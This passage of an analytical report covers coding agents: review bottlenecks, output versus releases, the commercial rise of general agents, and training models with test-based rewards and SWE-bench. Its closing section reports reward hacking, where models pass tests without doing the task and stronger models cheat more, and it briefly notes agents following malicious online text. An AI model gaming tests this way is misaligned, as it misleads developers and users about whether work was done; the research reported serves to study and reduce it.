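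The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers were not meeting the pull request target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing over the following months. The gain was 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, where it could be due to chance. This pattern fits METR's trial, which tested people on mature code.

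Quality did not obviously suffer. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. There were about 1.4 times as many reverts per developer because the total number of pull requests had grown, but reverts did not become a larger share of that total. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers had no records of system failures or customer complaints, so they can rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a gradual decline.

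The tools cost little compared with an engineer's pay. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026. That was about $19 per pull request, more than ten times the amount in July 2025. The attention the tools required from people was a larger burden than their price.

### Review becomes the bottleneck

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, but reviewers did not work twice as fast to keep up.

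| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| At least one written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automatic review by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The falling percentages understate the change, because they apply to a much larger total. The share without any human review rose from 11% to 32%. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, that means roughly nine times as many changes that no human had reviewed:

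3.1 × 32 / 11 ≈ 9

Reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests in total as before, but the number of pull requests grew much faster. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while approving roughly twice as many without comment. Many reviewers are therefore probably reading less closely, although an approval without a comment can follow a careful reading.

When people did review AI-written changes, the time from first review to merge was about 20% longer than for other changes of similar size by the same author, and reviewers wrote slightly more comments. So the extra code was not easier to check, and the company kept up mainly by merging more changes without human review.

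Other organisations show a similar decline in attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Humans reviewed a smaller share of the AI pull requests than of the others, with a median gap of 8 percentage points. But the gap vanished when the analysis gave every contributor equal weight, so a few very productive people probably caused it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. Some of those may have contained hidden AI work, or reviewers may have had less time for everybody.

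### The burden on open-source maintainers

A company can hire reviewers or change its rules, but an open-source project often depends on a few people who know the code well, and strangers can send them as many pull requests as they like. Xu and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that AI-assisted programming concentrates maintenance on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

Rejected changes take up maintainers' time without benefiting the project. If each pull request takes 20 minutes to review, a project spends about 26 minutes of review per merged change at the human merge rate in Kraishan's data (20 / 0.764), and about 47 minutes at Copilot's. The Copilot pull requests with review records also received an average of 3.6 human reviews each, more than those of any other agent.

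This doesn't show that strangers were sending the projects large numbers of unrequested changes. A developer starts Copilot's cloud agent by assigning it a problem report, so the person who reviews the result may well have asked for it. If so, she could decide whether using the agent was worth her reviewing time, a choice that a maintainer doesn't get when somebody spends two minutes producing a change and sends it unrequested.

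### Can agents review the code instead?

If code is now written faster than people can review it, teams can automate the review too. Qodo, which sells a reviewing agent, reports that 80% of pull requests receive no human comment when such agents are in use. The figure doesn't show whether the agents did the reviewers' job or the code went without proper review.

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied pull requests written by coding agents on GitHub. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests that only reviewing agents had commented on, and abandoned 34.9%. They merged 68.4% of the 1,176 that only humans had commented on, and abandoned 21.6%.

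A maintainer who finds a change uninteresting may never comment on it, which leaves it in the group reviewed only by agents and also makes it unlikely that anybody will merge it. The lower merge rate in that group therefore does not necessarily mean that reviews by agents are worse.

Chowdhury and colleagues then examined the comments on the 98 abandoned pull requests that only agents had reviewed. In 60% of these, fewer than a third of the comments raised a serious issue such as a crash, a security hole or a design fault. They think this noise contributed to the abandonment, but they did not examine the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. Noisy comments still make extra work for whoever has to sort through them to find the useful ones.

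Results were better at the company that He and colleagues studied, which moved most of its reviewing to AI without a rise in the share of changes that were reverted. But an AI reviewer has trouble catching some kinds of mistake. If it relies on the shop's existing tests, for example, it will miss a misread rounding rule just as the coding agent did. A second model from the same developer may also miss the same mistakes as the first.

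### From more code to more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers to find out how much of the extra code ends up in published software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. They avoided comparing developers in the same period because many who appeared not to use AI may have been using it privately.

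The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column sums the increases for the three kinds of tool, as the researchers do for their headline figures.

| | Code completion | Agents a developer supervises | Agents that work alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
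| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

The best-known comparison is between a 180% rise in coding activity and a rise of only 30% in releases, but the first figure covers all three kinds of tool and the second covers only two. Without the agents that work alone, commits rose by 145%, still nearly five times the rise in releases. If the errors are independent, the published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval for releases of about 21% to 40%, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

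The result also differs by product. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but there was no detectable change for Codex or Copilot's agent mode. Claude Code's early adopters may have been unusually skilled, so the difference does not prove that Claude Code is the better product.

The 180% is the average of each developer's percentage increase, so occasional programmers count as much as prolific ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 3 and another from 100 to 120, the average increase is 110%, but together they make only 22% more commits. The least active developers had the largest percentage increases, so total output rose by less than 180%.

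People may also adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI program for packaging software. Its adopters made 23% more commits. If that whole increase came from busy periods, most of the effect of supervised agents would remain. But the 20% rise in releases is small enough for this bias to matter, so the true gain may be lower.

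### Why does finished software lag behind?

A release needs more than code. People have to decide what to build, check the changes, make them work together and judge when the result is ready. Demirer and colleagues describe this as a chain of stages, from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases. Each stage combines the output of the one before with human effort. If the previous stage produces G times as much and human effort stays the same, their fitted model gives an increase G′ at the next stage, where

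1 / G′³ = 0.75 / G³ + 0.25

If a developer writes twice as much code (G = 2), the next stage produces 43% more. Applying the formula four more times gives 8% more releases. Even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, because the steps that humans still do limit the gain, as in Amdahl's law.

The researchers fitted the model's two parameters to the results for code completion, which helps only with writing code. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the ceiling. This suggests they also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. The model is a simplification, with two parameters fitted to five results, but it explains why a tool that saves a little time near the end of the process can increase releases more than one that saves a lot at the start.

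The other studies show what some of the human work consists of:

- In review, the workload per person doubled at the company that set itself a target.
- In testing, METR's maintainers would have turned down about half of the changes that had already passed, so the tests did not finish the checking.
- In coordination, developers opened 65% more pull requests with supervised agents but published only 20% more releases. One release can combine many pull requests, and somebody has to settle any conflicts between them.

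People don't have to keep doing any of these steps, and agents have already taken over part of the reviewing. The number of releases could grow faster than it has so far if agents safely take over more of the later steps, or if companies check less. Counting releases would not distinguish between the two.

### More apps, but no more users

Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces and found increases in all but SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Google's app store had been shrinking for years, but its monthly count of new apps recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000.

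People did not use more new software as a result. The total number of ratings or downloads that each month's new programs received in their first three months was roughly stable in Apple's and Google's stores. It fell for Chrome extensions, where it had already been falling. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues go too far when they infer from this last figure that the additional apps did not give people better matches for their needs either. A smaller share of a larger total can still be a larger number. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would have reached ten ratings (2 × 14 / 21 ≈ 1.33).

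Weak demand has at least two possible explanations, which the researchers cannot tell apart. The additional apps may be poor because their makers spent too little time testing and improving them. Or they may be as good as earlier ones but hard to find, since people's time and the space at the top of search results have not doubled. Better coding agents could help with the first problem but would make the second worse.

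Download counts also miss much of what people build with agents. Demirer and colleagues' data leave out programs that people make only for themselves and software that companies make for their own use, which may save money without ever having an outside customer. At least one person enjoys the strategy game that Willison's agent spent 12 hours improving, but the game would add almost nothing to an app store's download counts.

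## Were coding agents the first to succeed, and are they general?

Download counts also leave out the jobs coding agents do that are unrelated to publishing software, such as sorting files or preparing a budget. Because of those jobs, some people call Claude Code and its rivals the first general AI agents to succeed commercially. Coding agents have a good claim to be first, though customer-service agents were not far behind. Whether coding agents are general depends on whether one judges them by what they can do or by what customers pay for.

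### A test for "first"

To count as the first success, a system should choose its own steps, handle varied tasks and have many paying customers. ChatGPT was a large business before any coding agent was, and it supplied much of the $13 billion that OpenAI earned in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. But ordinary chat doesn't qualify because it is tool AI, which doesn't choose its own steps.

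Judging which agents first succeeded "at scale" requires a revenue threshold. A billion dollars of annualised revenue is reasonable but arbitrary, and a lower threshold makes it less clear which agents came first.

| Candidate | Chooses its own steps | Range of tasks | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading algorithms, recommender systems | Yes | One kind of decision | Billions |
| AutoGPT | Yes | Almost anything, in principle | None to speak of |
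| Browser and research agents from OpenAI | Yes | Websites, written reports | Part of ChatGPT subscriptions |
| Manus | Yes | Wide | Over $100 million (December 2025) |
| Sierra | Within the client's rules | Customer service | Over $400 million (November 2026) |
| Agentforce | Within the client's rules | Mainly customer service and sales | Over $1.5 billion (July 2026, wide definition) |
| Claude Code | Yes | Mainly software | Over $2.5 billion (February 2026) |

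Trading algorithms buy and sell without human approval, and did so profitably long before language models existed. Jane Street, which relies heavily on such software, reportedly made about $10 billion from trading in the second quarter of 2025. Recommender systems choose which posts and advertisements each person sees. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, nearly all of it from advertising that depends on these systems. Trading algorithms and recommender systems are autonomous and very valuable, but each does a narrow task and can't take on unrelated work such as reconciling an invoice.

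The developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT in March 2023 as a free program that called OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. A user typed in a goal, and the model divided it into steps and tried to carry them out. The project received more than 100,000 stars on GitHub within weeks, but the agent often repeated itself or lost track of the goal. AutoGPT used much the same loop as Claude Code, but GPT-4 was not yet good enough to run it.

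OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used websites by clicking and typing, and at first only subscribers on the $200-a-month plan could try it. Later that year, OpenAI built a similar Agent Mode into its browser, Atlas. Ars Technica's reviewers recall in *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) that its automated tasks tended to stop after a few minutes. In July 2026, OpenAI announced it would wind down Atlas as a separate product. OpenAI sold these agents as part of ChatGPT, so they have no separate revenue to compare.

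The same is true of deep research, a ChatGPT feature released in February 2025 that searches the web for several minutes and writes a report. It chooses what to read but leaves acting on the report to the user, so it is closer to Karnofsky's tool than to an agent.

Manus is a better candidate. Its start-up launched it in March 2025 as a general agent that could browse, write code and produce documents, and announced in December that recurring revenue had passed $100 million. Claude Code's run-rate revenue had passed $1 billion by then. Manus shows that people would pay for a general agent in 2025, but on a much smaller scale than for Claude Code.

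### Customer-service agents

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, offers agents under the name Agentforce, and the start-up Sierra sells similar ones. If the shop used one, the agent could read the customer's complaint about the half-price item, look up the order, check the shop's policy and correct the invoice. It would choose these steps itself, but only from the actions the shop had allowed, and it could not fix the code that got the price wrong.

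Agentforce comes closest to challenging Claude Code. Salesforce reported that its recurring revenue passed half a billion dollars in the quarter to October 2025, up 330% in a year. By July 2026 it exceeded $1.5 billion, up more than 240%, as Salesforce announced in August. Working backwards from that growth rate gives a figure for July 2025:

$1.5 billion / 3.4 ≈ $440 million

Claude Code's run-rate that month was just over $200 million. If the threshold were, say, $300 million, Agentforce would have passed the test before Claude Code. Cursor had already reached $500 million in June 2025, but some of its customers were paying mainly for code completion.

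Agentforce's figures need more caution than that comparison suggests. In the quarter to July 2026, Salesforce began to include its other AI products in them, such as Slackbot, its workplace chat assistant, and Headless 360, which lets outside AI software use Salesforce. A customer who connects another company's agent to Salesforce may therefore add to Agentforce's revenue. Even the older definition seems to have been broad. Growth of 330% to $500 million implies nearly $120 million in October 2024, but Agentforce went on general sale only in the last days of that month.

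Recurring revenue also measures what customers have agreed to pay, which can rise before the agents do much work. Of the 18,500 Agentforce deals that Salesforce had closed by October 2025, only a little over half were paid. ChannelNews' *Salesforce accélère avec Agentforce mais les partenaires attendent encore les retombées* describes a survey by the bank TD Cowen of the partner firms that install Salesforce's products for customers. None thought Agentforce was driving orders yet, although a third reported a strong rise in interest, with trials and first purchases, and 56% expected sales to pick up once projects had matured.

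Salesforce also publishes a count of "Agentic Work Units", its own measure of its agents' work. This could be a better guide than contracts, but its definition has changed too. Salesforce reported a total of 7.0 billion in July 2026 and 15.2 billion in December, with 7.2 billion of the December total coming from the latest quarter. That leaves 8.0 billion for the earlier period, a billion more than first reported, apparently because the count now includes Fin and Qualified, two other agent products. Chief executive Marc Benioff said bookings for AI products had risen 180% in a year, according to MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. Demand is clearly growing, but it is hard to say how much of it is for agents.

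Sierra is smaller and easier to interpret. LeBigData's *Sierra lève 950 millions pour s’imposer sur le marché de l’enterprise AI* reports that Sierra's recurring revenue reached $100 million at the end of 2025 and $150 million early in 2026. By November it was over $400 million, according to CIOL's *Sierra Seeks $1.75 Billion in Series F Funding at $30 Billion Valuation*.

Sierra charges for completed tasks, such as a resolved complaint or a processed insurance claim, instead of for tokens. Gwern's premise is that customers want results, and Sierra's pricing fits this better than Claude Code's, because a Claude Code customer on metered billing also pays for failed attempts. Sierra's pricing also gives it a reason to avoid failures, although Sierra and its customers must agree on when a complaint counts as resolved. LeBigData puts Sierra's resolution rate at Singtel, a telecommunications company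 in Singapore, above 70%.

A coding agent was the first to reach a billion dollars. Claude Code had passed that mark by early December 2025, and Agentforce followed some months later, helped by a wider definition. The claim that coding agents were the first to have any paying customers would be much harder to defend.

### Why a coding agent can do other work

In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) writes that Claude Code is a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. He means it can help with any computer task that someone could do by running code or terminal commands, which covers nearly everything for a user who knows how to ask.

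Suppose the shop's accountant wants to know which invoices customers have not paid. She gives the agent a folder with a spreadsheet of invoices and a bank statement. The agent opens both files, then writes and runs a short program that matches payments to invoices by amount and reference number. Forty invoices have no match. The agent looks at some of them, finds that one bank combines several payments into a single line, changes the program and runs it again. It then saves a list of the nine invoices still unpaid. The accountant never sees the program and may throw it away, but the agent has followed the same loop as in the rounding example.

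Here the agent writes code only as a means of doing the job, whereas in the rounding example the code was the product. An agent that can write a new program for each job does not need its makers to foresee the job, while a customer-service agent depends on the actions its owner has set up. This is the strongest argument for calling coding agents general, but it applies only to work that the agent can reach through a computer and for which it has the necessary information. If a customer told the accountant by phone that his payment would be late, the agent could not learn this from the folder.

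Claude Code's users discovered this range of uses before Anthropic marketed it. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) reports that developers first used the product for coding, as the company expected, "and then quickly began using it for almost everything else". iDNES.cz reports that people with no programming experience also used it to sort documents and do routine office work, and that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has it pay his parking fines. But these people had to work in a terminal, which many office workers have never opened.

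### Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026 to remove that obstacle. The user gives Claude access to a folder and describes a job in a chat window, such as turning photographed receipts into an expense spreadsheet. Claude makes a plan, works through it and reports on its progress. It can read and change only what the user has given it access to, and it asks before taking significant actions. But Anthropic warned at launch that Claude could delete files if it misread an instruction, or follow malicious text it found online.

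At launch, Claude Cowork ran only on Macs and was available only to customers who paid $100 or $200 a month (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). Within a month, Anthropic had opened it to all paying customers and released a Windows version.

According to company insiders quoted by VentureBeat, the team built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. That speed reflects well on Claude Code as a programming tool, but it was possible largely because Cowork uses the same foundations. The loop, the file tools and the permission system, which take the most work to build, were already general, so the team did not have to write them again.

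Most people use Cowork for office work. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* reports an Anthropic analysis of 1.2 million sessions from May 2026, which an automated system sorted into 20 categories.

| Category | Share of Cowork sessions |
|---|---|
| Business processes and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
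| Running software and its infrastructure | 7.0% |
| Research | 6.4% |
| Data analysis | 5.8% |
| Document processing | 4.1% |
| Sales operations | 4.0% |

The largest category includes combining scattered status updates into one report and reconciling spreadsheets. Anthropic emphasises in *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* that more than 90% of use was not software development. That figure treats the fourth row as non-software, although most people would call it software work and the Codex study counted it as engineering. With both rows included, software accounts for 15.7% of sessions and everything else for about 84%.

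These percentages describe only Cowork, not all of Anthropic's agents, because developers still use Claude Code for most of their programming. If there were one Claude Code session for every Cowork session, and all the Claude Code sessions were for software, non-software work would make up about 42% of sessions across both products. With ten Claude Code sessions for every Cowork session, it would make up under 8%.

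### ChatGPT Work

OpenAI took the same route. In April 2026 it introduced shared agents for office teams, which OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes as "powered by Codex". ChatGPT Work, which also uses Codex technology, followed on 9 July. It can collect information from a company's email, calendar and files, produce documents and slides, and work for hours. It can also repeat a job on a schedule, such as updating a presentation whenever feedback arrives by email.

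At the launch, OpenAI reported that its finance team had cut the work of closing the monthly accounts from days to hours, and that an early customer, Zapier, had found "seven figures in potential sales" among neglected enquiries. OpenAI chose these examples to promote the product, and the potential sales may not have become actual ones. The examples are better evidence of what kinds of work people were handing over than of how well it went.

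Both companies have since made it harder to separate agents from chat. OpenAI merged the Codex and ChatGPT desktop apps in July. In September, Anthropic began merging Cowork into ordinary Claude conversations, so that Claude decides whether a message needs a quick answer or longer work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Brings Cowork And Design Capabilities Into Claude Conversations*. Customers can now use an agent without choosing to, so later counts of agent users are weaker evidence of what people prefer.

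### How far has use spread beyond programmers?

Knowledge workers other than developers made up about 20% of Codex users in June 2026, and OpenAI said their numbers were growing more than three times as fast as developers'. On 9 July it said that more than 1 million of more than 5 million weekly users worked with Codex outside software development, still about a fifth. Both numbers are rounded minimums, so they could hide a modest increase in the share. If the number of developers grew by 10% a month and the number of knowledge workers by 30%, the two groups would be the same size after about eight months, but small groups often grow quickly at first, so the difference in growth rates may not last.

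Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* reports that knowledge workers' use of Codex rose by 110% in a week for data analysis and by 37% for research. Growth of 110% a week would multiply use about 1,700-fold in ten weeks, so that rate can only have held briefly. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) treats the rates only as a guide to direction. The firm also thinks OpenAI published its report to win back attention from Anthropic's Claude, particularly Cowork, while both companies were preparing to sell shares.

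A user's profession also doesn't reveal what they use the agent for. OpenAI's knowledge workers mostly made reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts, but some built small tools that they would previously have asked an engineer for. Staff at the Mid-Ohio Food Collective, an American food bank, thought of a game in 2017 that would let families choose healthier meals the way people choose partners on a dating app. They never found time to build it until Claude Code helped them, according to iDNES.cz. The staff were new to software development, but it was not a new kind of work for the agent. The accountant with the unpaid invoices was a new user who also gave the agent a new kind of work.

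### Who pays for it?

The best argument against calling these products general comes from their revenue. An Anthropic investor told Hindustan Times that revenue from agents follows an "extreme power law", meaning that a few customers, and a few people within each, account for much of the spending. The heaviest users are nearly always software engineers. By this measure, Claude Code is a specialised product for software engineers that other people also find useful.

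The investor is anonymous and gave no percentage, but other evidence supports the claim. In Anthropic's study of its API, software engineering accounted for far more tool calls than any other field. But spending exaggerates the difference in usefulness between coding and other work. An engineer who runs three agents all day uses far more tokens than a manager who asks for one report, even if the report is worth more to the company than any of the code.

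Anthropic and OpenAI have also set up consulting businesses to help companies use agents. A person familiar with Anthropic's venture, Ode, told Hindustan Times that more than half of the clients whose processes it had redesigned had raised their profits by at least $10 million. If that is accurate, agents can be valuable outside programming, but these clients needed outside help, whereas Claude Code's first users were programmers who installed it themselves. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud-storage company Box, thinks good products and sales could matter more than having the best model.

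Agents for personal errands have also started to compete. Hindustan Times mentions Instinct and Meta's Muse, which can arrange a dinner with friends or find tickets for a sold-out concert. These agents arrived too late to challenge the claim that coding agents succeeded first, but they suggest that a general agent does not have to start as a product for programmers.

Coding agents are therefore general in how they work and increasingly in who uses them, but their income still comes mainly from software work. A general agent has succeeded commercially in the sense that customers are paying for general technology. There is not yet evidence that they would pay nearly as much for it if it weren't used for programming.

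### How good is the office work?

There is much less independent evidence on the quality of agents' office work than on the quality of their code. The most useful case comes from Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school. Early in 2026, he asked Claude Code to update a paper on voting by mail that he had published five years before. With little prompting, the agent gathered new data, ran the analysis, made the tables and figures, and drafted a new paper. Hall then hired a graduate student to check everything by hand.

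Hall told Axios that the agent "did a lot right", but it had failed to collect some necessary data and had recorded other data incorrectly. He concluded that it needed close supervision by someone with a doctoral student's knowledge. This is one paper, written before several better models came out, and statistical research is closer to programming than most office work is. But Hall was not selling the agent, and he paid for a check that few users would make.

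Missing data are a particular problem because the finished tables can look complete. If the shop's agent missed a second bank account, its list of unpaid invoices would be wrong, and the accountant could find the error only by checking the bank's records. If that takes as long as matching the invoices herself, the agent saves her no time.

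## Why did software engineering come first?

Explanations of why coding agents succeeded first usually begin with how quickly their work can be checked. The programmer in the rounding example could run thirteen tests in seconds, while the accountant had no quick way to check the agent's list of unpaid invoices. Johnston and colleagues describe software development, which OpenAI originally designed Codex to do, as a field where AI output is useful, economically important and "comparatively easy to verify".

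Other features of software could have helped. Programmers work in text and commands, publish much of their code, can undo most mistakes, and already review one another's changes. They earn high wages and rarely need a licence, and the people who build coding agents also use them. Comparisons with other fields can test these explanations. A feature was not enough by itself if agents lagged in another field that shares it, and it was not necessary if agents did well in a field without it.

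### How a model learns from tests

Customers can use tests to find out whether a fix works. Tests are even more useful to the model's developer, who can also use the results to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a score, called the reward, for each attempt. The developer then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reward is verifiable if a program can compute it, for example by running tests.

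Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, applied this method to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model. They started with 21,336 real bugs and other problems from about 3,400 GitHub projects and kept 7,249, dropping those with unclear descriptions or with tests that gave different results on repeated runs. The training then repeated these steps:

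1. The model receives a bug report and the project's code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests that will judge its work.
2. It makes ten separate attempts, each in its own sandbox. In each one it searches files, edits code and runs commands, as a coding agent does for a customer.
3. A program runs the hidden tests on each result. An attempt scores 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail, minus a penalty if it took too many steps.
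4. The training program compares each score with the average of the ten. It adjusts the model so that the actions in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on the attempt's advantage. If R is its score, m the average score of the group and s the standard deviation (a measure of how much the ten scores vary), then

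advantage = (R − m) / s

Suppose three of the ten attempts succeed and none takes too long. The average reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each success has an advantage of about +1.5 and each failure about −0.65. Every action in an attempt, even a pointless one, gets the same advantage because the tests check only the final code. Over thousands of attempts, useful actions appear more often in the successful ones.

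If all ten attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. On a task it solves one time in ten, this happens in about 35% of groups (0.9¹⁰). One remedy is partial credit. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) rewarded the share of new requirements that an attempt met, but gave it zero if it broke anything that worked before. Under that rule, the agent's first fix for the shop would have scored zero, because it corrected the price of one item but broke the price of another.

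Before the reinforcement learning, Golubev and colleagues trained the model to imitate 6,548 of its own successful attempts. They measured each stage on SWE-bench Verified.

| Stage | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| After imitating its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| After more reinforcement learning, with longer attempts allowed | 39.0% | 58.4% |

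The final model solved more problems in one attempt than the original did in ten. No stronger model supplied the answers, so the improvement came from the model's own attempts and the tests. But some of the early gain came from learning to use the harness, since the original model often failed because it formatted its commands badly.

The method still helps much stronger models. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open model, on 1,700 coding tasks that experts had written. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. On SWE-Marathon, which tests building complete systems, it went from solving 1 of 20 tasks to 5, although none of its training tasks were that long. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks. They ran the trained model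 only once on each benchmark, and the SWE-Marathon result especially could change a good deal on a second run.

### Does the gain carry over to other work?

Gwern predicted that learning to act would make a model more intelligent, even at work that a tool could do. The two experiments above provide only weak support, because a model that practises programming should get better at programming. Training a model in one field and measuring its performance in another is a better test.

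In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 5.8 percentage points. After the training, it reread less of what it had already seen and ran a formal test in nearly twice as many attempts. The researchers (also at Surge AI) think it had learned to keep track of a long task and check the result. This supports Gwern's view that practice at acting teaches something general, but SWE-Bench Pro also requires the model to act, so the result doesn't show that the benefit extends to tasks that don't.

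In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) tested work that a tool could do. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 on software problems alone, and it also improved elsewhere:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what a piece of code will output | 61.9% | 75.5% |
| Mathematics, ignoring how the model formats its answer | 70.9% | 73.7% |
| General knowledge and language | 86.5% | 86.8% |

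However, during this training the model only received the relevant files, wrote one fix, and earned a reward based on how closely the fix resembled the human one. It did not act on an environment and see the result, so the study is evidence for learning by trial and error, but not for the extra benefit that Gwern expected from such interaction.

The gains also have limits. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in others. Training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither reliably helped with legal, financial or medical questions. Training on those less structured subjects did help with mathematics and code, which fits the result from office work.

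The models were small and answered single questions, so larger agents may transfer more of what they learn between fields. But the results suggest why success in programming did not immediately bring success in law. Even if "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems", as Gwern writes, developers need a reliable reward for each kind of problem, and they had one for software early.

His claim has held up in part. Practice at acting improves agents, including at agent tasks they did not practise. But none of these experiments shows that this practice makes a model better at giving advice than the same amount of training without acting.

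### SWE-bench as target and measure

Tests also gave competing developers a common measure of progress. SWE-bench, the benchmark on which Devin scored 13.86%, contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with tests that fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. It also comes with tests that pass both before and after the fix, which are used to detect whether a proposed fix breaks something else.

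The problems in SWE-bench were real jobs that somebody needed done, so a higher score looked like progress towards a product. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) calls it one of the benchmarks that laboratories love to list when they release a model. Law has benchmarks too, such as LegalBench, but a model can answer legal questions without doing a lawyer's job.

SWE-bench also influenced how models were trained. Developers collected thousands of other GitHub problems in the same format, trained models on them, and used SWE-bench to test the results. Mehta and colleagues point out that such a score doesn't show whether a model has learned to finish realistic work or has only learned the conventions of one benchmark. The selection of problems was also narrow, since 850 of the 2,294 come from Django, a toolkit for building websites.

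In 2024 OpenAI tried to improve the benchmark by paying experienced engineers to review 1,699 of the problems and keeping 500 as SWE-bench Verified. On 23 February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on this version too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

One issue was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another, the description covered one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

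The 59.4% is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If no model could solve those fairly, the highest score achievable by fair means would be about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers. The problems and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on knowledge of Django's later release notes.

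OpenAI now recommends SWE-Bench Pro, where it found much less of this contamination, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the older benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI still thinks SWE-bench Verified provided a strong signal when it was new, and agents had become a large business by the time the benchmark stopped being useful, so its faults do not mean that the early progress was illusory.

### When an agent passes the tests but misses the purpose

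A test checks only what its author thought to check. If developers reward a model for passing tests, it may learn to pass them without doing the job, a problem known as reward hacking. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) argues that better tests cannot permanently remove the problem, because a stronger model finds weaknesses that a weaker one missed.

The team reduced the model's use of shortcuts by filtering out poor tasks and monitoring how the model reached its results as well as whether the tests passed. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of shortcut solutions fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate of legitimate solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both rates are shares of the same set of tasks, the total score fell from about 69% to 61% even though the model became more useful, so a developer who looked only at the total would have preferred the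 worse model.

Stronger models can make the problem worse. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) altered coding tasks so that a model could pass the tests only by cheating. Leading models often did, and stronger ones generally cheated more. *SpecBench* (2026) compared agents' results on hidden tests with their results on tests they could use while working, and found that the gap grew as tasks became more complex.

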